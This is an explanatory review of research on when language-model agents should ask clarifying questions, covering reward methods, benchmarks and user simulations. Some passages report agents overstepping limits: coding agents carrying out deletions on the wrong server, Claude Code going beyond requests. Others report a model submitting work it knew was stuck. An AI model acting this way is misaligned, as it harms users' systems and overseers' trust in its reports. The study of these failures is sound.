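When the user means March and the answer raises its probability from 0.3 to 1, the reward is log₂(1/0.3) = 1.74 bits. A question about the laptop's colour that leaves the probability at 0.3 gets 0. When the user means January, the reward for the useful question is only log₂(1/0.7) = 0.51 bits. If 70% of the simulated users mean January, the average reward is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74 = 0.88 bits, which is the expected information gain of a question that reveals the month. Rewarding the gain from each answer is therefore equivalent, on average, to rewarding the expected gain, provided the hidden facts occur with the probabilities the scoring model assigns them.

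### CIGAsk and its counterfactual reward

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses a reward of this kind in a method called CIGAsk. In one example, the simulated user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table lists this accounting figure for both 2018 and 2019. After the user replies to the model's question, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the right answer with and without the reply in the conversation. The reward for the question is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, multiplied by 0.3 and limited so that one question can't dominate.

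Suppose the frozen model gives the right figure a probability of 0.4 without the reply. "Which period are you asking about?" gets the reply "as of December 31, 2019", which raises the probability to 0.9. The gain is ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81, so the reward is 0.24. "Could you provide more context?" gets a restatement of the original request and earns roughly nothing. (The probabilities are invented, but both exchanges come from the paper.)

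A model that never tries asking can't learn to ask from this reward. CIGAsk therefore adds 0.3 when the model asks at least once about a request that annotators labelled ambiguous. It subtracts 0.3 when the model doesn't ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus. The reward also includes the accuracy of the final answer.

The main test used 1,952 questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o as the simulated user. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures word overlap with the right answer.

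| Training | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to choose whether to ask | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| CIGAsk without the information reward | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk without the ambiguity bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| CIGAsk, scored by the model in training | 0.607 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

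Both parts of the reward helped. Without the bonus, the model asked less often, and more of its questions failed. Sometimes it asked a question and then wrote the user's reply itself. The frozen copy also helped, because a model that scores its own questions changes the scoring standard as it learns.

The model asks about 26% of clear requests, and only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. In 100 requests, it would therefore ask about roughly 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about three in five of its questions would be unnecessary.

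The bonus encourages this. If a request is ambiguous with probability a, asking earns an average bonus of 0.3a − 0.3(1 − a), while not asking earns −0.3a, so asking is better whenever a is above 1/3. If answering a clear request directly also earned 0.3, the threshold would be 1/2. But the bonus can't be the only cause, because the same training made Gemma-2-9B ask for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

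### Paying for the calculation once

BED-LLM and similar systems list hypotheses and score questions at every turn. Three projects from 2026 move that work into training, an approach called amortisation. The trained model then writes its next question directly.

Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues published the first of these, ASIG, in July 2026 in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on Twenty Questions with 1,000 targets in 20 categories. Part of the reward was the question's EIG, calculated from the model's own list of targets and predicted answers, as in BED-LLM. The rest was 5 points for a right guess and −1 for any other turn, counted over three turns. The table shows how often the models found the target in two new categories.

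| Model and category | Before training | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| 7B, plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| 14B, animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
| 14B, plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

ASIG was 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM and outperformed it in two of the four cases. Hartmann and colleagues didn't test the two rewards separately, so it is unclear how much EIG contributed. Part of the smaller model's improvement came with a greater tendency to guess specific targets, which the reward for correct guesses directly encourages.

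A weak model's own list of targets and predicted answers may also be a poor basis for scoring its questions. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, October 2026) replaces both with outside sources. Its method, AR-BED, computes EIG over a fixed list of 200 animals, using GPT-5's probability of each answer for each animal. The model being trained, a small version of Gemma 4, reasons before it asks, and the reward applies to both the reasoning and the question.

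AR-BED found 43.3% of animals that weren't among its training targets. It did better than ASIG and BED-LLM on animals, plants and countries, and about as well as ASIG on celebrities when ASIG was also allowed to reason. A game took AR-BED 39 seconds and BED-LLM almost 40 minutes. Rewarding the expected gain instead of the gain from a single answer raised success on animals from 34.0% to 43.3%, probably because the reward depended less on luck, but lowered success on celebrities from 23.3% to 17.3%.

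The outside list still has to cover the right possibilities. When Kriz and colleagues used 100 mammals instead of 100 varied animals, success on animals fell from 41.3% to 16.7%. Every target on the list was a mammal, so "Is it a mammal?" got almost no credit in training, although it is a good question about animals in general.

Training can also teach a model to plan more than one question ahead. In an experiment with 32 invented diseases, one medical test reveals nothing about the disease but shows which other tests will be informative. A reward for immediate EIG is zero for that test, for the same reason that a one-step system would never ask when Ann is free. A model rewarded over two steps learned to run that test first and identified 75.0% of diseases after five tests, compared with 30.2% for a model rewarded over one step. In Twenty Questions, rewarding more than one step helped only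 slightly.

In November, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, took a different approach and trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate a conventional program that tracks its own beliefs and chooses questions by EIG. The program played three kinds of puzzle:

- finding the outputs of three hidden logic circuits after 18 queries
- choosing the film a user would like best from a list of 40, after 10 comparisons between other films
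- guessing a five-letter word from a list of 40, with feedback on each letter

One version of the model imitated only the program's questions and final decisions. Before each action, another version also wrote a summary of the program's beliefs, such as how much the user cares about each attribute of a film.

| Measure | Before training | Actions only | Actions and beliefs | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
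| All circuits right | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Best film chosen | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Attempts per word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Written beliefs made little difference for the circuits, where each answer is already part of the solution. For the films, the model has to combine ten answers into a judgement about 40 new films. Giving the actions-only model the program's questions and answers didn't help; it still chose the best film 8.5% of the time. An exact calculation based on the model's own questions and answers chose it 30.5% of the time. The model had collected useful information but couldn't use it to choose well. Grand and colleagues found the same weakness in Battleship.

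The quality of the questions also mattered. With written beliefs, a model that imitated a program asking random questions chose the best film only 17.6% of the time. A model that imitated Llama-3.1-70B, a poor teacher, solved none of the circuit puzzles.

### Does the skill transfer?

The October and November papers seem to disagree about whether a model can learn to ask good questions in general. Kriz and colleagues trained on animals and saw improvements on plants, celebrities and countries. Li, Chang and Garcia trained models on two of their puzzles, tested them on the third, and found no useful transfer.

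On new circuit puzzles, the model trained on words and films asked worse questions than the untrained one. Its questions gathered enough information to identify the circuits in 4.7% of cases, down from 45.7% before training. Attempts per word fell from 30.6 to 30.0 and success with films rose from 2.2% to 2.8%, but these differences are small enough to be chance. Every puzzle in these tests used the same outer format, so unfamiliar formatting doesn't explain the failure. The researchers also trained models to rank possible questions by EIG, but that skill didn't transfer either.

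Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as new. Moving from animals to countries changes the subject but keeps the same game, question format and three possible answers. A model that has learned to split animals into large groups can try the same approach with countries, using facts it already knows. Moving from films to circuits changes what the model can ask, what the answers mean and how to use them.

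The training also differed. AR-BED rewarded any informative question, and the model could reach it through its own reasoning. The November model learned to reproduce the moves and notes of a program written for each puzzle, which may encourage it to memorize a procedure. The October results provide some support for the role of reasoning, since a version trained without it did worse than the original model on plants, though better on celebrities and countries. But no experiment has compared rewards with imitation on the same tasks, so the cause remains uncertain.

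MediQ, a simulated medical consultation, is a harder test for the reward-based methods. A model questions a patient played by another language model, then answers a multiple-choice question about the case. Hartmann and colleagues tested their Twenty Questions models on it without any medical training. The models' earlier training hardly transferred, as accuracy rose only from 46.7% to 47.6% for the smaller model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the larger one.

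Kriz and colleagues report larger gains on MediQ, but they first trained a separate model on Twenty Questions about diseases. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on skin conditions that weren't in its training list (four more correct diagnoses out of 95) and from 84.8% to 90.2% in specialties it hadn't trained on (five more out of 92). The model had moved from a game to a consultation, but it had already practised asking about diseases.

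The results suggest that a model's training in asking questions carries over to new subjects within a familiar kind of task, but much less to new kinds of task. For now, a developer who wants an assistant to ask well about deleting files should train it on requests to delete files. Li, Wu and Meng say that CIGAsk transfers across datasets, but they effectively take this same approach, since they retrain the model on each dataset with the same settings.

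### Costs, stakes and unhelpful users

Most of these methods treat the burden of asking crudely or leave it out. Zhang and colleagues use it only to break ties. AR-BED doesn't penalize questions, and the November puzzles mostly limit their number. ASIG's −1 per turn and CollabLLM's penalty for text do account for the burden, but training builds them into the model. If users are busier than the developer assumed, the developer has to retrain the model, whereas a system that calculates VoI only needs a new value for the burden of asking.

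A model trained to ask can also ask far too often, as the fine-tuned model did in the breakfast test. SGP, one of the methods Li, Wu and Meng use for comparison, addresses this with an adjustable penalty. But on the financial tables, it asked about only 42.9% of ambiguous requests and still asked about 20.6% of clear ones.

The information rewards leave out the stakes, as EIG does. CIGAsk's threshold of 1/3 doesn't change with the stakes either, since its bonus depends only on whether annotators called the request ambiguous. A reward for the outcome of the whole conversation could include the stakes, if wrong deletions lost more points than right ones earned. CollabLLM's document, code and mathematics tasks had no such losses.

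The simulated users are also unusually helpful. CIGAsk's user is given a precise intent and told to answer only what the model asked, in under 20 words. When Li, Wu and Meng used a 3-billion-parameter model as the user instead of GPT-4o, its replies often contradicted its intent. In one case it said research and development when the intent was administrative expenses. Good questions stopped earning rewards because the replies were wrong. The trained model asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous requests, and the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677.

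A mistaken reply can do lasting damage if training never shows the model how to recover. In the word puzzle, the program that Llama imitated never made a mistake in its list of remaining words. In 15 games, the two models that imitated an EIG program and wrote down their beliefs dropped the secret word from their own lists. They solved only three of those games and often repeated the same wrong guess until they ran out of attempts. A user who says "January" but means March could leave an assistant in the same position, unless its training includes users who make mistakes and correct them.

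## How well models ask when a task depends on it

*From Questions to Decisions* tests work closer to an office job than the guessing games and simulated conversations described so far, which mostly reward a model for reaching the right answer. In its benchmark, Ask2Decide, an agent draws up a plan, such as a delivery route or a staff rota, from a short request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a program, has facts about today that are missing from the records, and the agent can learn them only by asking. Each of the 43 tasks is an optimization problem, so a program called a solver can calculate how much each hidden fact could change the best plan.

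### What a missing fact can change

In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles and must minimize the total distance. In the records, vehicle 1 has until 11:40 to return to the depot, but today it has to be back by 10:00. If the shortest routes with the 11:40 deadline total 100 km, the benchmark's figures imply that the shortest routes with the 10:00 deadline total 135.3 km.

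A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one. If the deadline turns out to be 10:00, the 100 km routes have a loss of 1. If it turns out to be 11:40, the 135.3 km routes have a loss of 0.353. The longer routes have the better worst case, so the fact's regret is 0.353. In general,

regret = the smallest value, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true).

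The operator also knows that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40. The same routes are best whether or not this is true, so its regret is 0, even though it sounds just as important. Of the 235 hidden facts in Ask2Decide, 95 are look-alikes of this kind. An agent that asks about everything will uncover them as often as the facts that matter, but one that works out what its plan depends on should uncover fewer of them.

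A fact that lowers the best possible result isn't always worth asking about either. In a task about blending sweets, using the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800. The best blend stays the same, so the regret from not asking is 0.

Regret measures the worst case, whereas VoI depends on probabilities. If the agent gives the 10:00 deadline a probability of 1%, the short routes have an expected loss of 0.01, so asking about the deadline has a VoI of 0.01. At 50%, the long routes are better, and their expected loss of 0.18 is the VoI. The VoI peaks at 0.26, when the probability is 26%, while the regret is 0.353 at every probability. A fact with no regret has no VoI at any probability, so the look-alikes are valid controls, but an agent can't tell from the size of the regret which question to ask first.

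Regret also depends on what the agent already knows. Once the agent has learned every other hidden fact, the regret of the 10:00 deadline falls from 0.353 to 0.007, while that of a 25-minute limit on each ride rises from 0 to 0.141. A system that looked only one question ahead would therefore assign no value to asking about the ride limit first. The researchers calculated regret only for an agent that knows none or all of the other hidden facts, so a look-alike could still matter to an agent that knows some of them.

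### Asking about the facts that matter

The agent could exchange up to 15 messages with a simulated operator before submitting its first plan. The table shows the results for four models. The "facts given" column comes from a separate run in which the agent received every hidden fact at the start.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan can't be carried out | Loss, facts missing | Loss, facts given | Learned facts that matter | Learned look-alikes |
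|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

When the models were given every fact, only 5% to 28% of their plans couldn't be carried out, so they could solve most of these problems when fully informed. When they had to ask, all except GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost nothing, uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the look-alikes that didn't. This small preference for facts that mattered is uncertain because each model attempted each task only once. It disappeared on the 17 larger tasks with exact solutions, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the look-alikes.

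The agents had their own solver, so they could have checked how the best plan would change if vehicle 1 had to return earlier, then asked about the deadlines that changed the plan. The researchers suggest building an agent that does this but haven't tested one.

The test is harder than working in an ordinary office because the operator answers only questions about specific objects, so "Has anything changed today?" gets no useful reply. This rule stops an agent from collecting every fact with one question, but a sensible colleague would start with that question.

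After a rejection, the agent could revise its plan twice. The average loss fell to between 0.42 and 0.62, and even GLM-5.3 Flash's share of unworkable plans fell from 98% to 58%. Rejections therefore partly make up for the questions an agent fails to ask, if somebody checks the plan before it takes effect.

### Simulated users and real ones

To see how people answer, the researchers had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. People often said only that the plan was wrong. The default simulated operator, a language model with a simple prompt, left the fact out of only 7% of its replies.

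That kind of reply is enough to choose between the two backups, because ruling out one leaves the other. It is much less useful for a timetable with dozens of rides. If real corrections contain less information than simulated ones, REVOIR will overestimate the value of acting first and waiting for a complaint.

The first plan was unworkable in 48% of sessions with the default simulated operator and 33% of sessions with people, but final plans failed slightly more often with people. A simulated user can therefore make asking look harder than it is, and recovering from a bad first plan look easier.

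The researchers then built a calibrated operator, CalOp, that copies how often people hint, reject or explain. It left out the correcting fact in 48% of replies. Across 11 measures of reply style, CalOp was on average about half as far from people as the default operator was. But the resulting plans were not clearly more similar to those made with people. The agent's final plan was optimal in 82% of cases with people, 83% with the default operator and 77% with CalOp, and these differences could be due to chance.

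The main results may also be too pessimistic about work with real people. With CalOp as the operator, DeepSeek's first plan was unworkable in 16 of the 24 smaller tasks. At least 14 of those were among the 22 tasks that people had also handled, where the failure rate with people was 33%. The rate was higher with CalOp even though the main evaluation used a different solver with a longer time limit. A likely reason is that the main evaluation's software enforced the rule about specific questions, while participants were only asked to follow it. With people and with both simulated operators, performance was still much better when the facts were provided than when the model had to ask for them.

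Studies of customer-service tasks found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, varied less and pushed back less when the conversation went wrong. Many also rated the agents more favourably than people did. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model behind the simulated user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulation underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. It was least accurate as a substitute for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

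Most of the methods for choosing questions covered earlier rely on simulated users, so their exact gains may not carry over to people. Some of those gains are smaller than nine points. Comparing two methods with the same simulated user is safer than relying on either score alone, but the comparison can still favour a method that suits users who answer fully.

### Noticing a gap, deciding to ask and choosing the question

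An agent may submit a bad plan because it didn't notice that anything was missing, because it noticed and went ahead anyway, or because it asked about the wrong thing. Ask2Decide mainly measures the result, while other studies distinguish between these causes.

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether models ask about the ambiguity they recognize. They gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognized many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When asked to answer the same questions, the Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in only about 5% of ambiguous cases. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

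Models do ask less often than they recognize ambiguity, but the gap is probably smaller than those figures suggest. Most models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that labelled every question ambiguous would score 100% at recognizing ambiguity. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, recognizing about 90% of the clear questions but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones. The prompt for the second test also included an instruction to answer, which discourages asking. The models tested were old by late 2026, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

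Choosing the right question is a separate difficulty. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives models problems that one missing fact would settle, and the model has to pick the question that would supply it. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, picked correctly in 98% of school mathematics problems written as equations, but in only 50% of logic problems and 42% of planning problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91% on school mathematics problems written in words and 8% on planning problems. The missing quantity in school mathematics is usually easy to spot from the equations, whereas in a planning problem the model has to work out which unknown fact would change the plan, much as in Ask2Decide.

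*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) extended this to problems with up to four missing facts. In its logic problems, a model has to decide whether a statement is true and can ask for one fact at a time. When asked how many facts were missing, models answered "none" in only 0.6% of cases, though the question itself hints that something is missing. When two were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right two facts more than 40% of the time, or exactly the right three more than 20% of the time. Telling models how many facts were missing helped only a little.

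The models did better when they could ask, see the reply and ask again. The table shows how often they got enough information to determine the answer, and what they did when three facts were missing.

| Model | Enough information, one fact missing | Enough information, three missing | Right answer, three missing | Questions asked, three missing | Kept asking after they had enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
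| GPT-5 | 100% | 96% | 97% | 4.7 | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 98% | 90% | 95% | 5.1 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 41% | 68% | 2.8 | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 38% | 70% | 3.2 | 29% |

The Gemini models were worse at asking questions than their accuracy suggests. Each problem has one version where the statement is true and one where it is false, so a model that stops asking too early still guesses correctly about half the time.

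GPT-5 collected enough information largely by continuing to ask, and this test doesn't penalise questions. If a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned 0 and each question lost 0.1, GPT-5 would average 0.50 with three facts missing, the same as guessing immediately. Its behaviour is fine when asking means a quick search through records, but may not be when a busy person has to answer.

How well models asked also varied by subject. In a test about gene regulation, a model had to find the initial states of four genes to predict the final state of another. Gemini 3.1 Pro collected enough information in 91% of cases and GPT-5 in 52%, although GPT-5 had done better on logic. A developer can't infer from one kind of task how well a model will ask in another.

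Models could usually recover from a poor first question. When a model's first question on a logic problem missed but its next one asked about a relevant fact, it was almost as likely to end up with enough information as when it started well. The difference was within five percentage points for 12 of the 14 models compared. On the harder problems, the models differed mainly in whether they kept looking for relevant facts.

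### Questioning a patient

Doctors rarely get a complete description of a case, and a wrong guess can harm the patient. MediQ (2024), the simulated consultation described earlier, was an early attempt to test models under these conditions, but its final scores are hard to interpret because a model can do well without asking anything useful. Huang and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter model got roughly 60% to 70% of the cases right from the initial description alone.

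Their own medical test avoids this by withholding findings that determine the right recommendation. It draws on 59 diagnostic pathways from textbooks and guidelines. The pathway for pelvic pain, for example, begins with whether the pain is acute or chronic, which determines the next examination. The model receives the first part of a pathway and has to ask for the rest.

Asking the right question was often not enough to get the right answer. With one finding missing, Qwen3-4B asked about it in 92% of cases but chose the right recommendation in only 50%. With ten irrelevant topics added to the list of permitted questions, it asked about the missing finding in 74% of cases and chose correctly in 44%, and its average number of questions rose from 3.1 to 5.3. Qwen3-4B is a small model, but the larger models also tended to do worse when they asked in the wrong order, even if they eventually collected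 every finding.

The test treats every question as equally burdensome, which is unrealistic in medicine. The pelvic pain pathway includes the duration of the pain, a pregnancy test and the result of a laparoscopy, which is keyhole surgery. Asking how long the pain has lasted takes a few seconds, but surgery carries risks that its benefits should justify. A model that always asked for the most informative finding could send patients to surgery far too often. Neither this test nor MediQ shows that a model is ready to question real patients.

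### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

Coding agents often discover missing details while they work, after making decisions that depend on those details. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions, and the colleague reveals a missing detail only if asked about it.

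The table shows the share of tasks each model solved at least once in three attempts, both when it was given every detail and when it had the option to ask.

| Model and task | Solved, details given | Solved, must ask | Missing details asked about | Questions on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
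| GPT-5.4, databases | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |

These falls are so steep partly because a task needs every missing detail. An agent with an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four details would ask about all four only 14% of the time. The researchers also kept only tasks that models could almost never solve by guessing. Guessing probably works more often on ordinary requests, since a sensible default is often what the user wanted.

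The GPT models mostly didn't notice what was missing and carried on with wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more, but in 45% of the database failures classed as problems of alignment with the request, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues saw the same gap between doubt and action in AbstentionBench.

Asking everything at the start wouldn't solve the problem. Claude asked about only 11% of the missing details when it could read a database request but not look at the database, compared with 61% when it could explore. An agent may not realize that "rating" is ambiguous until it sees seven columns of ratings. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) identify which details matter in long tasks without a solver by removing a detail, running agents on the incomplete version, and checking whether the results fail, vary or stay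 the same.

More reasoning doesn't seem to make coding agents ask more questions. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), nearly all models asked fewer questions than the tasks needed, and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer than the ordinary one. REVOIR's tests showed a similar pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more, but many of its questions missed the important ambiguities.

*CONTRA* (2026) tries to find questions whose answers would change what the program does, which is close to calculating their value of information. On the same benchmark, its F1 score for asking the necessary questions was 19.9, which is low but higher than the scores of the coding agents Claude Code (9.6) and OpenHands (10.6).

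Training can improve how models ask. Trinh and colleagues gave a model with 32 billion parameters a reward of 0.3 for each question about a missing detail and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of details found. Without that final reward, asking a question raises the expected reward whenever the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its results on software tasks, and vice versa. This is more encouraging than the failed transfer between puzzles, but both kinds of task used the same simulated colleague and the same kinds of missing detail. The reward also doesn't depend on the stakes, so a question about a deletion gets the same reward as one about a label.

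Wrong guesses do the most harm when an agent has access to working systems. Playtech.ro's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, a Romanian news report, describes a study called *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, which gave Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode 2,208 incomplete requests about running computer systems. Between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs broke at least one of the limits set for the test. For example, an agent might carry out a deletion correctly but on the wrong server. Warnings about the consequences didn't make the agents significantly less likely to go ahead when the target was unclear. Wang and colleagues likewise found that raising the penalty for a wrong answer barely changed how often models abstained.

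In a separate study in the same report, Claude Code went beyond the request in 17.1% of the matched tests when it had no explicit instruction to get the user's consent, and in none of them when it had one. Such an instruction seems to work better than a description of what could go wrong, although it may also lead the model to ask about harmless steps.

### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Benchmarks use tasks that require asking, so they don't show how often agents ask in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns and new users in about 5%.

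Claude Code stopped for many reasons besides unclear requests. Claude itself classified 35% of the stops as offering the user a choice between approaches, 13% as clarifying a vague or incomplete request, 12% as obtaining passwords or access, and 11% as getting approval before acting. If every stop counts as a question, an agent may therefore appear to ask often while asking about very few misunderstandings.

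Claude asks more often when tasks are more complex. Anthropic sees this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. It isn't possible to tell from the data how often Claude should have asked and didn't. But 32% of user interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and some of those probably replaced a question that Claude could have asked earlier.

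Models ask at very different rates in the same setting. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of 100 sessions of simulated office work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. GPT-5.2's questions were usually specific, such as whether to use figures for the financial or the calendar year, while Claude's were broader. Whether either rate is good depends on how many of the tasks were missing information worth asking for.

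### How people decide whether to ask

For comparison, people consider both uncertainty and stakes when deciding whether to ask. *Act or Clarify?* gave 125 participants scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender can list everything, mention only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, or ask what the customer would like. Participants chose to ask more often when they didn't know the customer's taste, but mainly when the full list was long. With a short list, they tended to list everything.

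The researchers explain this with expected regret, which is the value of information of a perfectly informative question. Ask2Decide uses worst-case regret instead. A short answer that suits the customer is worth 1, one that doesn't is worth 0, and the full list is worth 1 minus the effort of giving it. The fitted effort was 0.32 for a long list and 0.11 for a short one.

If the customer is about equally likely to want either kind of drink, the full list is the best answer, and its expected regret is just the effort. The fitted formula then gives about a 62% chance of asking with the long list and 44% with the short one. In this model, people become gradually more likely to ask as the expected regret rises, rather than switching from answering to asking at a sharp threshold.

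In another experiment, 118 participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to act or ask after an instruction. The stakes were low when a mistake meant getting a pot from the wrong cabinet, and high when it meant breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Having two possible targets instead of one raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but a third target didn't raise it further. Higher stakes raised the rating for asking by only 4.5 points and lowered the rating for acting straight away by 6.6.

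If the participants had followed a strict VoI calculation, their answers would have differed much more between the cabinet and the door. Opening another cabinet is about as easy as asking which one holds the pots, so asking has little value, however uncertain the person is. The participants also saw the question among their options, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have thought of asking. Their answers were predictions about imaginary situations, and no language model took the same test. Still, people adjusted at least somewhat to how bad a mistake would be, which the coding agents in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* barely did when warned.
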